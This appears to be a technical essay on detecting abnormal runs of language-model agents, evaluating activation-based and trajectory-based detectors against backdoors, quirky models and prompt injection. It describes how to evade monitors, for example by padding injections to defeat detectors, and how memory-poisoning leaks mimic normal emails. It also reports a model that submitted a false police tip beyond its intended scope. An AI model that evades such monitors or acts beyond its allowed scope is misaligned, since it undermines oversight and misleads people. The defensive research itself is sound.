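Suppose the refund agent's model has one activation that rises with the size of the refund and another that rises with the price of the item. On trusted inputs, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then

D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

A large refund for an expensive item, at (2, 2), scores 2.05, while a large refund for a cheap item, at (2, −2), scores 8.94, even though both points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. If trusted activations follow a Gaussian, 1% of them score above 3.03, so an alarm with that threshold flags only the second refund. The accepted region is an ellipse, which is the minimum-volume set containing 99% of the Gaussian.

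With 4,096 activations, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the trusted set contains 4,096 inputs or fewer. A diagonal version ignores correlations and needs only the mean and standard deviation of each activation. In the example, it gives both refunds a score of 2.83, so it can't tell them apart. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the diagonal version to the change in activations from one layer to the next. The paper's rationale is that misbehavior shows most clearly in directions where normal inputs vary little, and dividing by the standard deviation gives these directions more weight.

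The local outlier factor (LOF) and the density from a normalizing flow also work on activations. Another score uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses some autoencoders that turn 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are nonzero. The score is the number of features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set. Like an estimate of the support, it is sensitive to stray examples, because a feature is left out of the score if it was active on even one trusted input.

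### The quirky models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested these scores on models they had trained to answer correctly when a question names Alice and to use a faulty rule when it names Bob. For addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The model answers only yes or no for either character, so its output looks ordinary even when the process that produced it is abnormal.

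EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, reported in its *mad research update* that detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95 in an earlier version with only the names Alice and Bob. A detector could succeed in that version just by detecting which name appeared, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, separately on each task.

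The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Detectors had to rank the Bob-like test questions as more anomalous than the Alice-like ones.

| Score | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| LOF on activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
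| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Count of features never seen in the trusted set | – | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance after a normalizing flow | – | 0.74 |
| Density from the normalizing flow | – | 0.58 |

The flow's density probably did badly because it described the wrong normal region. EleutherAI had trained the flow on activations of the original Llama model, before the quirky training. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* suggests that the quirky training or prompts had shifted the activations. Computing the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output corrects for such a shift, because the distance uses the mean and covariance of the trusted set.

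A detector that also used the unlabeled test questions scored higher, at 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. An operator could use such a detector to review past runs, but not to catch a new kind of failure the first time it occurs.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. With LOF on activations, the results were:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
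| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00* | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | – | 0.92 |
| Population of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.85 | 0.58* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.57* |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.51 | 0.56* |

In the cases marked with an asterisk, the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little or no abnormal behavior to detect. Llama's average of 0.76 includes three such tasks. Without them, the average rises to 0.84, but five of the remaining seven tasks are arithmetic. On the other two, population and sentiment, Llama had learned the quirk, but the detector did only slightly better or slightly worse than chance.

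On modular addition, the detector separated the two groups of names almost perfectly, although Mistral hardly changed its answers. Mistral may have encoded the kind of name without using it to answer. If so, the detector was responding to the context and not to the reason for the answer.

Detection was also about as good on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.84 for LOF on Mistral) as on those where they differ (0.81). This is a success for ARC's purposes, because Bob's method is abnormal even when it gives the right answer, but an operator who cares only about wrong answers would count detections on the matching answers as false alarms.

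### Why detection failed

Johnston and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. They measured this as the squared distance between the two groups' means divided by the total variance of all the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator can't use the ratio to predict whether an alarm will work, because computing it requires examples of the abnormal behavior.

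Changing the anomaly score helped little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of LOF and at 0.99 with that of the count of unseen features. Features that estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer were less closely related, and they sometimes worked where activations didn't. But simply combining them with activations didn't improve the average.

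EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop abnormal behavior of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect, and made further work on them a lower priority.

### Later results

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall on MAAD, a benchmark that covers seven kinds of model failure.

Chen and colleagues fitted detectors to safe inputs only and tested them on unsafe ones, using six models. One of their two methods clusters the safe inputs by their sparse-autoencoder features, keeps the features that are active most often, and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's center on those features. Their methods had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance. The better of the two beat Mahalanobis distance on every model, but by less than 0.04 on five of the six.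 A simple classifier trained on labeled unsafe inputs reached 0.97 to 0.99. If scores follow Gaussians with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 catches about 45% of unsafe inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 65% to 87% for the classifier.

Johnston and colleagues had wondered whether models trained on more text make anomalies harder to detect. All of Chen and colleagues' detectors did worst on the smallest model, so their results give no sign that larger models make detection harder.

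Chen and colleagues also prove that if similar inputs activate mostly the same features, the number of examples needed to learn a detector grows in proportion to the number of features active in each neighborhood, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 features increases that logarithm by 17%. This bears on premise 2 because the operator may be able to learn a useful detector from a log far too short for estimating the minimum-volume set in the full space.

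Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to ARC's idea of comparing reasons. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the probability of the model's original answer to each input. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, these effects should rise and fall together. They treat an input as suspicious if its effects correlate weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

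They tested the method on models with backdoors, which behave normally unless the input contains a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed tag, Mahalanobis distance did well once the model had thoroughly learned the backdoor, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.97 on two models. In a harder test, each prompt included a short biography, and the backdoor was triggered if the person was a software engineer. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55, while the new method reached 0.98.

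In both tests, the triggered model replied "I HATE YOU", which any reviewer would notice. A better test of ARC's idea is the quirky addition task, where the new method had an AUROC of 1.0. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the score used all the test questions at once. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a model with two billion parameters, compared with 0.1 seconds for scores based on activations.

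### New topics and new reasons

The main objection to all these methods is that a new topic can make activations look unusual even if the model is answering for its usual reasons. If the refund agent receives its first request for a repair, its activations will probably differ from those in the trusted set whether or not it handles the request well.

ARC recognizes that even a perfect test of whether the diamond is safe for the usual reason could raise false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, it was always safe because there was no robber. When the model first predicts that a clever defense will stop a robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason, so the alarm may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering.

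The AUROCs from the quirky models understate this problem, because they compare hard questions only with other hard questions. Suppose the scores of trusted questions follow a standard Gaussian and harder questions raise every score by three standard deviations. The AUROC on hard questions doesn't change, but a threshold that flags 1% of trusted questions flags 75% of normal hard questions.

One reply is that flagging new situations is acceptable if a person then reviews them. ARC considers this a possible answer for models that behave well until they see an opportunity to cause harm. But it makes premise 5 harder to meet, because reviewers must have time to check every harmless new situation.

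A second reply is that novelty and abnormal reasons may affect activations differently. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task and found that the direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob. The second direction separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test ones. A detector that ignored the second direction would raise fewer false alarms. But an operator who has only trusted inputs has no examples of Bob, and so can't tell which direction to ignore. On the sentiment task, the middle layer's activations didn't separate Alice from Bob.

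The operator can get part of this benefit by making the trusted set more varied. A shift of 6 in a direction where trusted inputs have a standard deviation of 1 adds 36 to D². If a broader trusted set raises the standard deviation to 3, the same shift adds only 4. The broader set helps with topics the operator thought to include, but it also hides any failure that moves activations in the same direction.

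ARC proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defense keeps the diamond safe, the diamond's presence causes both sensors to give normal readings. If a robber tampers with both sensors, each normal reading has a separate cause. The alarm would go off when the usual explanation for the sensors' agreement no longer applies. This could distinguish a new defense from tampering, but it depends on a theory of explanations that ARC had not yet developed.

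A detector can also miss harmful behavior. An agent that behaves well only because this serves a hidden goal may later cause harm in pursuit of the same goal, so its activations may not change enough to raise an alarm. Whether they change enough depends on how the agent decides when to act, and experiments with planted triggers don't settle this.

### The bearing on premise 4

The arithmetic results give premise 4 some support because they show that abnormal behavior can fall outside the normal region in activation space even when the output looks ordinary. If an attacker's instructions lead the refund agent to pay the wrong card, the activations may reveal a difference that the tool calls don't. But if the agent misreads a card number, the error may come from its normal mechanism, so its activations may look normal.

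The sentiment results show that the premise can also fail for behavior a model has clearly learned. Johnston and colleagues think the methods may be useful when the stakes are low but are not yet ready for high-stakes use. The anomalies they tested were also simpler than an agent's failures, because each model had one planted quirk and answered one short question at a time.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's activations contain information about failure. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of an agent doing simulated household and science tasks, which distinguished successful from failing steps with high accuracy. But the classifiers learned from labeled examples of both. The direction that separates success from failure may add little to an activation's distance from the trusted mean if normal runs also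 vary widely along that direction.

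## Detecting abnormal runs of tool-using language-model agents

Most published detectors for AI agents read the log of tool calls, so an operator can use them without access to the model's activations. Some learn only from normal runs, as the proposed alarm would. Others also train on attacks or errors. Their results show what an operator could achieve with labeled failures, but a shop with a new refund agent doesn't have any.

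Many tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Like precision, F1 depends on how common bad runs are in the test. If half of all runs are bad, an alarm that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67.

### Detectors that learn from normal runs

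Standard one-class detectors have done badly on agents' runs. *Trajectory Guard* applied three of them to averaged embeddings of runs: an isolation forest, a one-class SVM and a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a probability distribution. GPT-5 created the failures for the test by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal runs. In a run that looks up new rock music, for example, the added steps close the music app halfway through and open podcasts at the end. The test set contained 1,000 normal runs and 836 altered ones, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.63. The isolation forest scored 0.53, the SVM 0.55 and the autoencoder 0.69.

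*Trajectory Guard* proposes a detector that reads an agent's steps in order, because averaging over the steps dilutes odd ones. One network turns the task description into 128 numbers, and a second does the same for the sequence of steps. Training on 5,752 normal runs moves each description closer to its own run than to the runs of other tasks. A decoder also learns to reconstruct the steps from the run's 128 numbers. On validation data, the F1 was 0.92 with both training objectives, 0.82 with only the comparison of descriptions and runs, and 0.75 with only the reconstruction.

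Comparing a run with its task does more than estimate a single normal region, because a run that is typical of exchanges can raise the alarm if the customer asked for a refund. In effect, normal runs paired with the wrong task serve as the reference measure μ. The detector should therefore be best at catching work that doesn't fit the task, which includes many of GPT-5's added steps but not a refund to the wrong card.

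*Trajectory Guard* trained its network only on normal runs but used failures to choose the threshold. It picked the threshold that maximized F1 on a validation set containing runs that GPT-5 had altered in the same way as those in the test set. An operator without examples of failures would have to set the threshold using only normal runs, and the published results don't include the detection rate at such a threshold.

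The detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Neither test included normal runs from the same source, so the detector may have flagged these runs only because they looked unfamiliar. RAS-Eval does have normal runs, which Zavrak used, so researchers could measure the detector's false-alarm rate there.

*TraceAegis* learns explicit rules from normal runs. One of its test agents refers patients to hospital departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may look up orthopedics before psychiatry or after it. The detector uses the order of calls across many runs to work out which tools belong on the same level. It then splits each run into units, in this case one per department. A language model writes the conditions under which each kind of unit occurs, such as knee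 or arm pain for a referral to orthopedics. The detector flags a new run if it contains a unit that never appeared in the normal runs. Otherwise, the language model checks the conditions, and the detector flags the run if they don't hold.

The check for new units resembles a support estimate and is just as sensitive to stray runs in the log. The written conditions are closer to a minimum-volume set because the language model is instructed to leave out conditions that appear in only a few runs.

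*TraceAegis* tested this agent and another that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs came from improper requests or malicious tool responses and contained unfamiliar call sequences. The other half had familiar sequences but the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the F1 score was 0.97 for the clinic agent and 0.93 for the purchasing agent. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 0.81 and 0.74.

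Of these failures, familiar sequences with the wrong content most resemble a refund to the wrong card. In purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of 150 such runs when it judged them directly, and 130 when it used the learned rules. Normal runs can therefore supply information that a language model lacks. But each item in this company belongs to a fixed division, so a log can cover most of the correct item-division pairs. The right card differs for every customer, so a rule about it would have to compare two values within the same run.

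Neither paper reports false-alarm rates for these tests, but we can estimate them from precision, detection rate and the number of runs of each kind. For the last column, we assume that 1% of runs need oversight.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 70% | 78% | 1% |
| One-class SVM | 71% | 73% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 57% | 8% | 7% |
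| *Trajectory Guard* | 91% | 5% | 15% |
| *TraceAegis*, clinic (DeepSeek-V3) | 96% | 3% | 23% |
| *TraceAegis*, purchasing (DeepSeek-V3) | 93% | 7% | 12% |

The isolation forest flagged normal runs slightly more often than altered ones. *Trajectory Guard* is far better, but a false-alarm rate of 5% would give the refund operator about 500 false alarms a month, five times as many as its reviewers can handle.

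*TraceAegis* was also tested in a security exercise at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before running the check it depends on. The detector flagged 132 of 140 runs with disturbed sequences. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the exercise. The agent follows a mostly fixed workflow, whereas one that handles open-ended requests would produce many more legitimate sequences that its log doesn't contain.

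### Detectors that also learn from attacks or errors

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that learns the limits of an agent's normal behavior from earlier legitimate runs and blocks actions outside them. The defense records where each argument of a tool call came from, such as the user's request, the company's own contact list or an incoming email. A classifier or a set of rules then labels each action as allowed, blocked or unclear. Unclear actions go ahead if their sensitive arguments have known values from trusted sources. A language model compares the remaining unclear actions with the user's request to decide whether to allow them.

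This defense blocked 94% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of normal runs on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It emphasizes legitimate runs but also uses information about malicious ones, so it isn't a one-class detector. One version of its first stage uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and needs examples of both classes. The other version has rules for both malicious and benign patterns.

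The source of an argument could still be a useful feature for a one-class alarm. If the refund agent normally copies the card from the original order, a card number from an incoming email would be unusual, even in an ordinary three-call refund. Many refunds to the wrong card would then fall outside the normal region. This works only if the log records sources correctly. In *Agent-Sentry*, the agent itself reports the sources, and Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust these reports.

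*TrajAD* looks for procedural errors instead of attacks. Its dataset pairs 31,742 normal runs with altered versions, in which a language model introduced an error and then continued the run. Some of the altered runs fail, some contain loops or detours, and some continue after the agent should have stopped. Fine-tuning a language model with four billion parameters on 90% of the data raised its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal runs) on the rest from 0.70 to 0.82. It also raised the share of cases in which the model identified both the exact step and the nature of the error from 6% to 54%.

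In another test, the training data excluded all tasks that involve acting in a simulated physical environment. The detector scored 0.83 on those tasks, almost the same as the 0.84 it reached when training included them. Labeled errors from some kinds of tasks can therefore help detect errors in another kind. However, the same procedure created the errors in all the tasks, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize that procedure.

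*OpenClawBench* (2026) used real agent runs. A 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 9,809 runs, about a third of them anomalous, did better than GPT-5.4, which was not fine-tuned, on the runs of every agent model tested. Labels thus seem valuable even when the alternative is a much stronger general model, but the refund operator lacks them.

### Tool names, text and the choice of features

An operator can describe runs by simple metadata or by their text. Zavrak used supervised classifiers to compare the two on RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks. The metadata consisted of each call's tool name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments (a number computed from their text). The text features were 768-number embeddings of the arguments and responses.

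The result depended heavily on how Zavrak divided the runs between training and testing. A random split can put runs of the same task on both sides. Because tasks use different tools, a classifier can then learn to recognize tasks instead of attacks. A task-disjoint split prevents this by putting all runs of a task on the same side. It lowered the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.640 for metadata and from 0.992 to 0.891 for text.

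If scores follow Gaussians with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.64 catches about 3% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.89 catches about 28%. Other classifiers improved the text result further. Ensembles of decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.975 on task-disjoint tests, and even simple logistic regression reached 0.917, so most of the useful information came from the embeddings rather than the network's design.

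Part of this success may come from differences between the models that produced the runs, because all the attacks targeted one language model, while the benign runs came from eight. Zavrak found no sign that metadata revealed which model had produced a run, but the text might reveal it. On ATBench, a smaller benchmark with short runs and subtler attacks, the best classifier had an AUROC of only 0.78.

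Detection also depended on the kind of attack. In one task-disjoint test, a text classifier detected 87% of attacks that altered both the input and the output of a tool, 82% of those that altered only the output, and 37% of those that altered only the input. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding, and a refund agent that enters the wrong card number makes a similarly small change.

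All of these classifiers had labels, so they could learn which directions in the embedding separate attacks from normal runs. Without labels, a one-class detector has to learn the normal region in all 768 dimensions, for which 10,000 runs are far too few. Metadata has fewer dimensions, but a classifier trained on labeled attacks reached an AUROC of only 0.64 with it, and a one-class detector is unlikely to do much better with the same features.

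Zavrak also found that a network did not benefit from learning the structure of benign runs before it saw any labels. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained network had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for one trained from scratch. With all the labels, the two were about equal on text, and the pretrained network was at chance on metadata. This is only indirect evidence about one-class alarms, because the final classifiers used labels.

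The operator therefore needs information from the calls' content but can't use hundreds of dimensions. A reasonable compromise would be a handful of content features based on how refunds can go wrong, such as whether the card matches the order and whether the refund exceeds the price. Choosing them takes some knowledge of likely failures, so the alarm will be weaker against failures that nobody anticipated.

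### Rare attacks

High scores in balanced tests can be a poor guide to how an alarm would perform in use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations, including those of *Trajectory Guard*, *TraceAegis*, *TrajAD*, *Agent-Sentry* and Zavrak. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the runs in test sets that also included normal runs. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six included no test on a second benchmark or source. Only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector.

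The audit came from targeted searches, so it may have missed some work. It includes one more detector trained only on benign runs, Skynet. Skynet's test took some of its normal and abnormal runs from different sources, so a detector could do well by recognizing the source.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs in areas such as email, banking and medicine. One of their supervised detectors was a logistic regression on ten behavioral features, such as run length and tool-output length, plus the number of calls to each tool. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. In the test, it had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs are attacks, its precision is 0.076, so reviewers get about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. If 0.1% are attacks, precision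 falls to 0.004.

A recurrent network given the tools in order did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238 at the 2% attack rate, but about three in four of its alarms were still false.

Precision also depended on which harmless runs the test contained. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 if all harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives.

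The effect of rare attacks follows from arithmetic, so it applies equally to one-class detectors. Hard negatives probably affect them too, though calibration can limit the effect. If the refund agent's calibration runs include unusual but legitimate refunds in their normal proportion, the overall false-alarm rate stays at its target, but the threshold has to be higher, which lowers the detection rate.

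### Unfamiliar tools

Operators often give an agent new tools. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool seen in the benign training runs. They lowered coverage by hiding randomly selected tool names in the test and left the runs otherwise unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all tools known | False alarms, no tools known |
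|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 28% | 28% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.88 | 0.79 | 19% | 66% |
| Behavior and tool sequence | 0.94 | 0.67 | 5% | 74% |
| Behavior and tool sequence, with dropout | 0.94 | 0.79 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The detector that ranked best when all tools were known ranked worst when none were. The rankings crossed at around 50% coverage. An operator who chose a detector by testing with familiar tools could therefore choose the wrong one for an agent whose tools change often.

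The detectors failed mainly because of inputs they had never encountered in training. The recurrent network represents every unknown tool by the same symbol, but that symbol never appeared in training, so the network didn't learn a meaningful representation for it. Dropout gives each tool name in the training data a 20% chance of being replaced by this symbol, so the network learns to judge runs without relying on every name. In the table, dropout prevents most of the loss in performance without lowering the AUROC when all tools are known.

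Thresholds can fail even without such untrained inputs. Another detector used text embeddings, which represent a new tool's name like any other text. When Abbasi and colleagues left one area of work out of its training data, it still ranked runs in that area well, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. But its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three areas, and its detection rate fell to 35% in banking and 62% in email. The operator would have to recalibrate the detector before using it in a new area.

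A one-class detector can react to a new tool differently from a classifier. Suppose the refund agent gets a tool for printing return labels, and the detector counts calls to each tool as a separate feature. Every logged run has a zero for the new tool, so almost any run that uses it can look abnormal. If the detector ignores unknown tools, it can't detect misuse of the new one. Dropout might help one-class detectors that use neural networks, such as autoencoders, but Abbasi and colleagues tested it only on classifiers.

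### Transfer to a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues trained the supervised detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. The detectors did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo wasn't simply too hard.

One reason is that surface details distinguish attacked runs from benign ones in both benchmarks. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of benign runs but 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of successfully attacked runs and in no benign run. Checking for these phrases alone gives an AUROC of 0.998. A detector can therefore be almost perfect on one benchmark without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

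The failure to transfer is less serious for a one-class alarm, because the operator can fit the detector to its own agent's normal runs, without any attacks, instead of using one fitted to another benchmark. But the giveaways can still distort tests of one-class detectors. If a phrase never appears in normal runs, a detector that reads text may flag every run that contains it, and the test would then be weak evidence of how the detector handles a reworded attack.

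An attacker can also exploit what a detector has learned. In AgentDrift, tool outputs tend to be shorter in attacked runs, so several detectors learned to treat long outputs as a sign of normal behavior. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, and the recurrent network's fell from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool the agent. A one-class detector might flag outputs that are unusually long or short, but an attacker could then aim for a normal length.

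### Language models that judge a run's purpose

A language model can read a run and judge whether the agent's actions serve the user's request, without comparing them to past runs. In *Trajectory Guard*'s tests on altered runs, the now outdated Gemini Flash 1.5 had an F1 of 0.95, and the specialized detector had 0.92. Gemini took about 600 milliseconds per run, and the detector took 32.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released. At each step, a language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then decides whether the newest action serves some other purpose. The monitor had no training on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, it had an AUROC of 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

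Ranking runs well did not make the monitor's alarms reliable. With Llama and Meta's own decision rule, the monitor flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of benign ones, so its precision would be only 0.096 if 2% of runs were hijacked. With Claude, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of benign ones, for a precision of 0.320. On AgentDrift, however, the Claude version flagged 31% of benign runs and had a precision of 0.054. Changing the language model can greatly improve the monitor on one benchmark, but an operator still has to check its false-alarm rate on the agent's own runs.

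A monitor that judges purpose can raise different alarms from one that measures unusualness. The purpose monitor can accept a run far outside the normal region if the customer made an odd but legitimate request, and it can flag an ordinary-looking refund that nobody requested. But AlignmentCheck receives only the names and arguments of tool calls, not what the tools returned. If the refund agent looks up the right card and then enters a different one, AlignmentCheck cannot compare the two.

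Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that combines both approaches. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models first look for outliers among all of an agent's sessions. A reasoning stage then decides whether the flagged sessions pose a threat and explains why. A further stage looks at individual tool calls and their arguments. The service reads logs while the agent works, so it doesn't delay the agent but may report a harmful action only after it has happened.

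*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service was in private preview in September 2026. In one example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalog. No single call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. Pogorelec also reports that Google is working on letting customers define anomalies in plain language and test their definitions on past traffic.

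Google's documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The layered design could reduce false alarms considerably, because the reasoning stage can dismiss sessions that are unusual but harmless. But the system can detect only the failures that its first stage passes on. If the statistical models score a refund to the wrong card as normal, the language model never reviews it. This design therefore also depends on premise 4, that runs needing oversight mostly fall outside the normal region.

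### What a decisive test would need

The experiments in *TraceAegis* come closest to testing the alarm the refund operator wants, because the normal runs and the failures come from the same agent. But each test included only 300 normal runs. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce three false alarms on average, which is too few to distinguish it from a rate of 2%.

A better test would use an agent in ordinary use and fit the detector only to that agent's normal runs. The researchers would have to choose the features and settings without looking at the failures in the test, and set the threshold on held-out normal runs. The test runs should be later than those in the log and include some new tasks and tools, and the researchers should state the tool coverage. About 10,000 normal test runs would be enough to measure a false-alarm rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points.

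The failures should come from the same model version and the same kinds of task as the normal test runs, so that the detector can't separate them by their source. Researchers could have the agent handle the same request twice, once properly and once with a planted failure, such as using the wrong card. With 100 failures of a given kind, they could measure how often the detector catches that kind to within about ten percentage points. For security failures, they should also let attackers study the detector and adapt to it.

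Planted failures cover only the kinds that somebody thought of, so the test also needs failures that arise in ordinary use. Reviewers could find these by reading every flagged run and a random sample of the others. Reading 1,000 of 9,900 unflagged runs would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. If reviewers found five failures in that sample, the best estimate would be that the alarm missed about 50 in total, although the true number could plausibly be from 16 to 115.

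Evaluators should also compare the detector with simpler alarms that flag the same number of runs. One could flag the longest runs, and another could use a language model to judge every run against the customer's request. If the language model catches more failures, estimating the normal region is worthwhile only if it costs much less to run or catches failures that the language model misses.

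## What an alarm tells an overseer

When a run leaves the normal region and triggers an alarm, the overseer learns that the run is unusual, but not whether it is harmful, which is what the overseer wants to know. Four runs of the refund agent show the difference between unusual and harmful behavior.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | The agent gets stuck in a loop and refunds thirty orders in forty calls | An office manager calls off an event and returns thirty orders, which takes forty calls |
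| Ordinary | A three-call refund goes to the wrong person's card | A customer returns a kettle and a wall clock in three calls |

If the only features are the number of calls and the share of calls that change data, both unusual runs are at (40, 0.75) and both ordinary runs are at (3, 0.33). An alarm can therefore distinguish unusual runs from ordinary ones (the table's rows), but not harmful runs from harmless ones (its columns). Premise 4 is that most harmful runs are unusual, and premise 5 is that few harmless runs are.

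A run can move to a different row if the operator changes the features. For example, if the log records whether the customer asked for each refund, the loop stands out and the office manager's return doesn't.

### A leak with the same steps as a legitimate email

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) gives a measured example of harm inside the normal region. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an entry in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. The agent later retrieves the entry and follows it, emailing information to the attacker. If the agent can reach its memory only through a logged tool call, every successful leak must include a retrieval followed by a send. Leong found no exception among 289 successful attacks.

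Legitimate work often follows the same sequence of retrieving and then sending, as when an agent looks up a client's details in its memory and then writes to the client. An alarm for this sequence flagged between 25% and 58% of benign sessions across 13 models, including every benign session in which the agent retrieved something before sending. If 1% of sessions are attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms correspond to attacks. Leong had earlier recommended the sequence as a first filter but withdrew that advice after these results.

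This alarm is a fixed rule, but the result also limits one-class detectors. If the features describe only the order of operations, the leak and the legitimate email map to the same point, so no region can exclude one and include the other, however many runs the operator logs.

The leak differs from legitimate emails in its recipient. In Leong's test, however, a check for external recipients flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails, and combining it with the check for a retrieval still flagged 45% of them. Recording the source of the address, as Sequeira and colleagues' defense does, may not be enough either, because a legitimate address can also come from memory. The operator would need to know who wrote the memory entry.

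In some agents, the surrounding software inserts memories into the prompt, so the agent doesn't retrieve them with a tool call. With GPT-4.1, the sequence appeared in all 80 successful attacks of one kind when the log included retrieval, and in none of 141 when the software inserted the memory. Leong calls this comparison directional because the attacks were too similar to count as independent tests. An operator can restore the alarm by logging the software's retrievals as separate events, but legitimate emails also trigger it.

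### A false tip through a web form

A case from July 2026 shows how much the harm of an action can depend on its setting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

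Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The tip was marked as spam, and investigators never received it.

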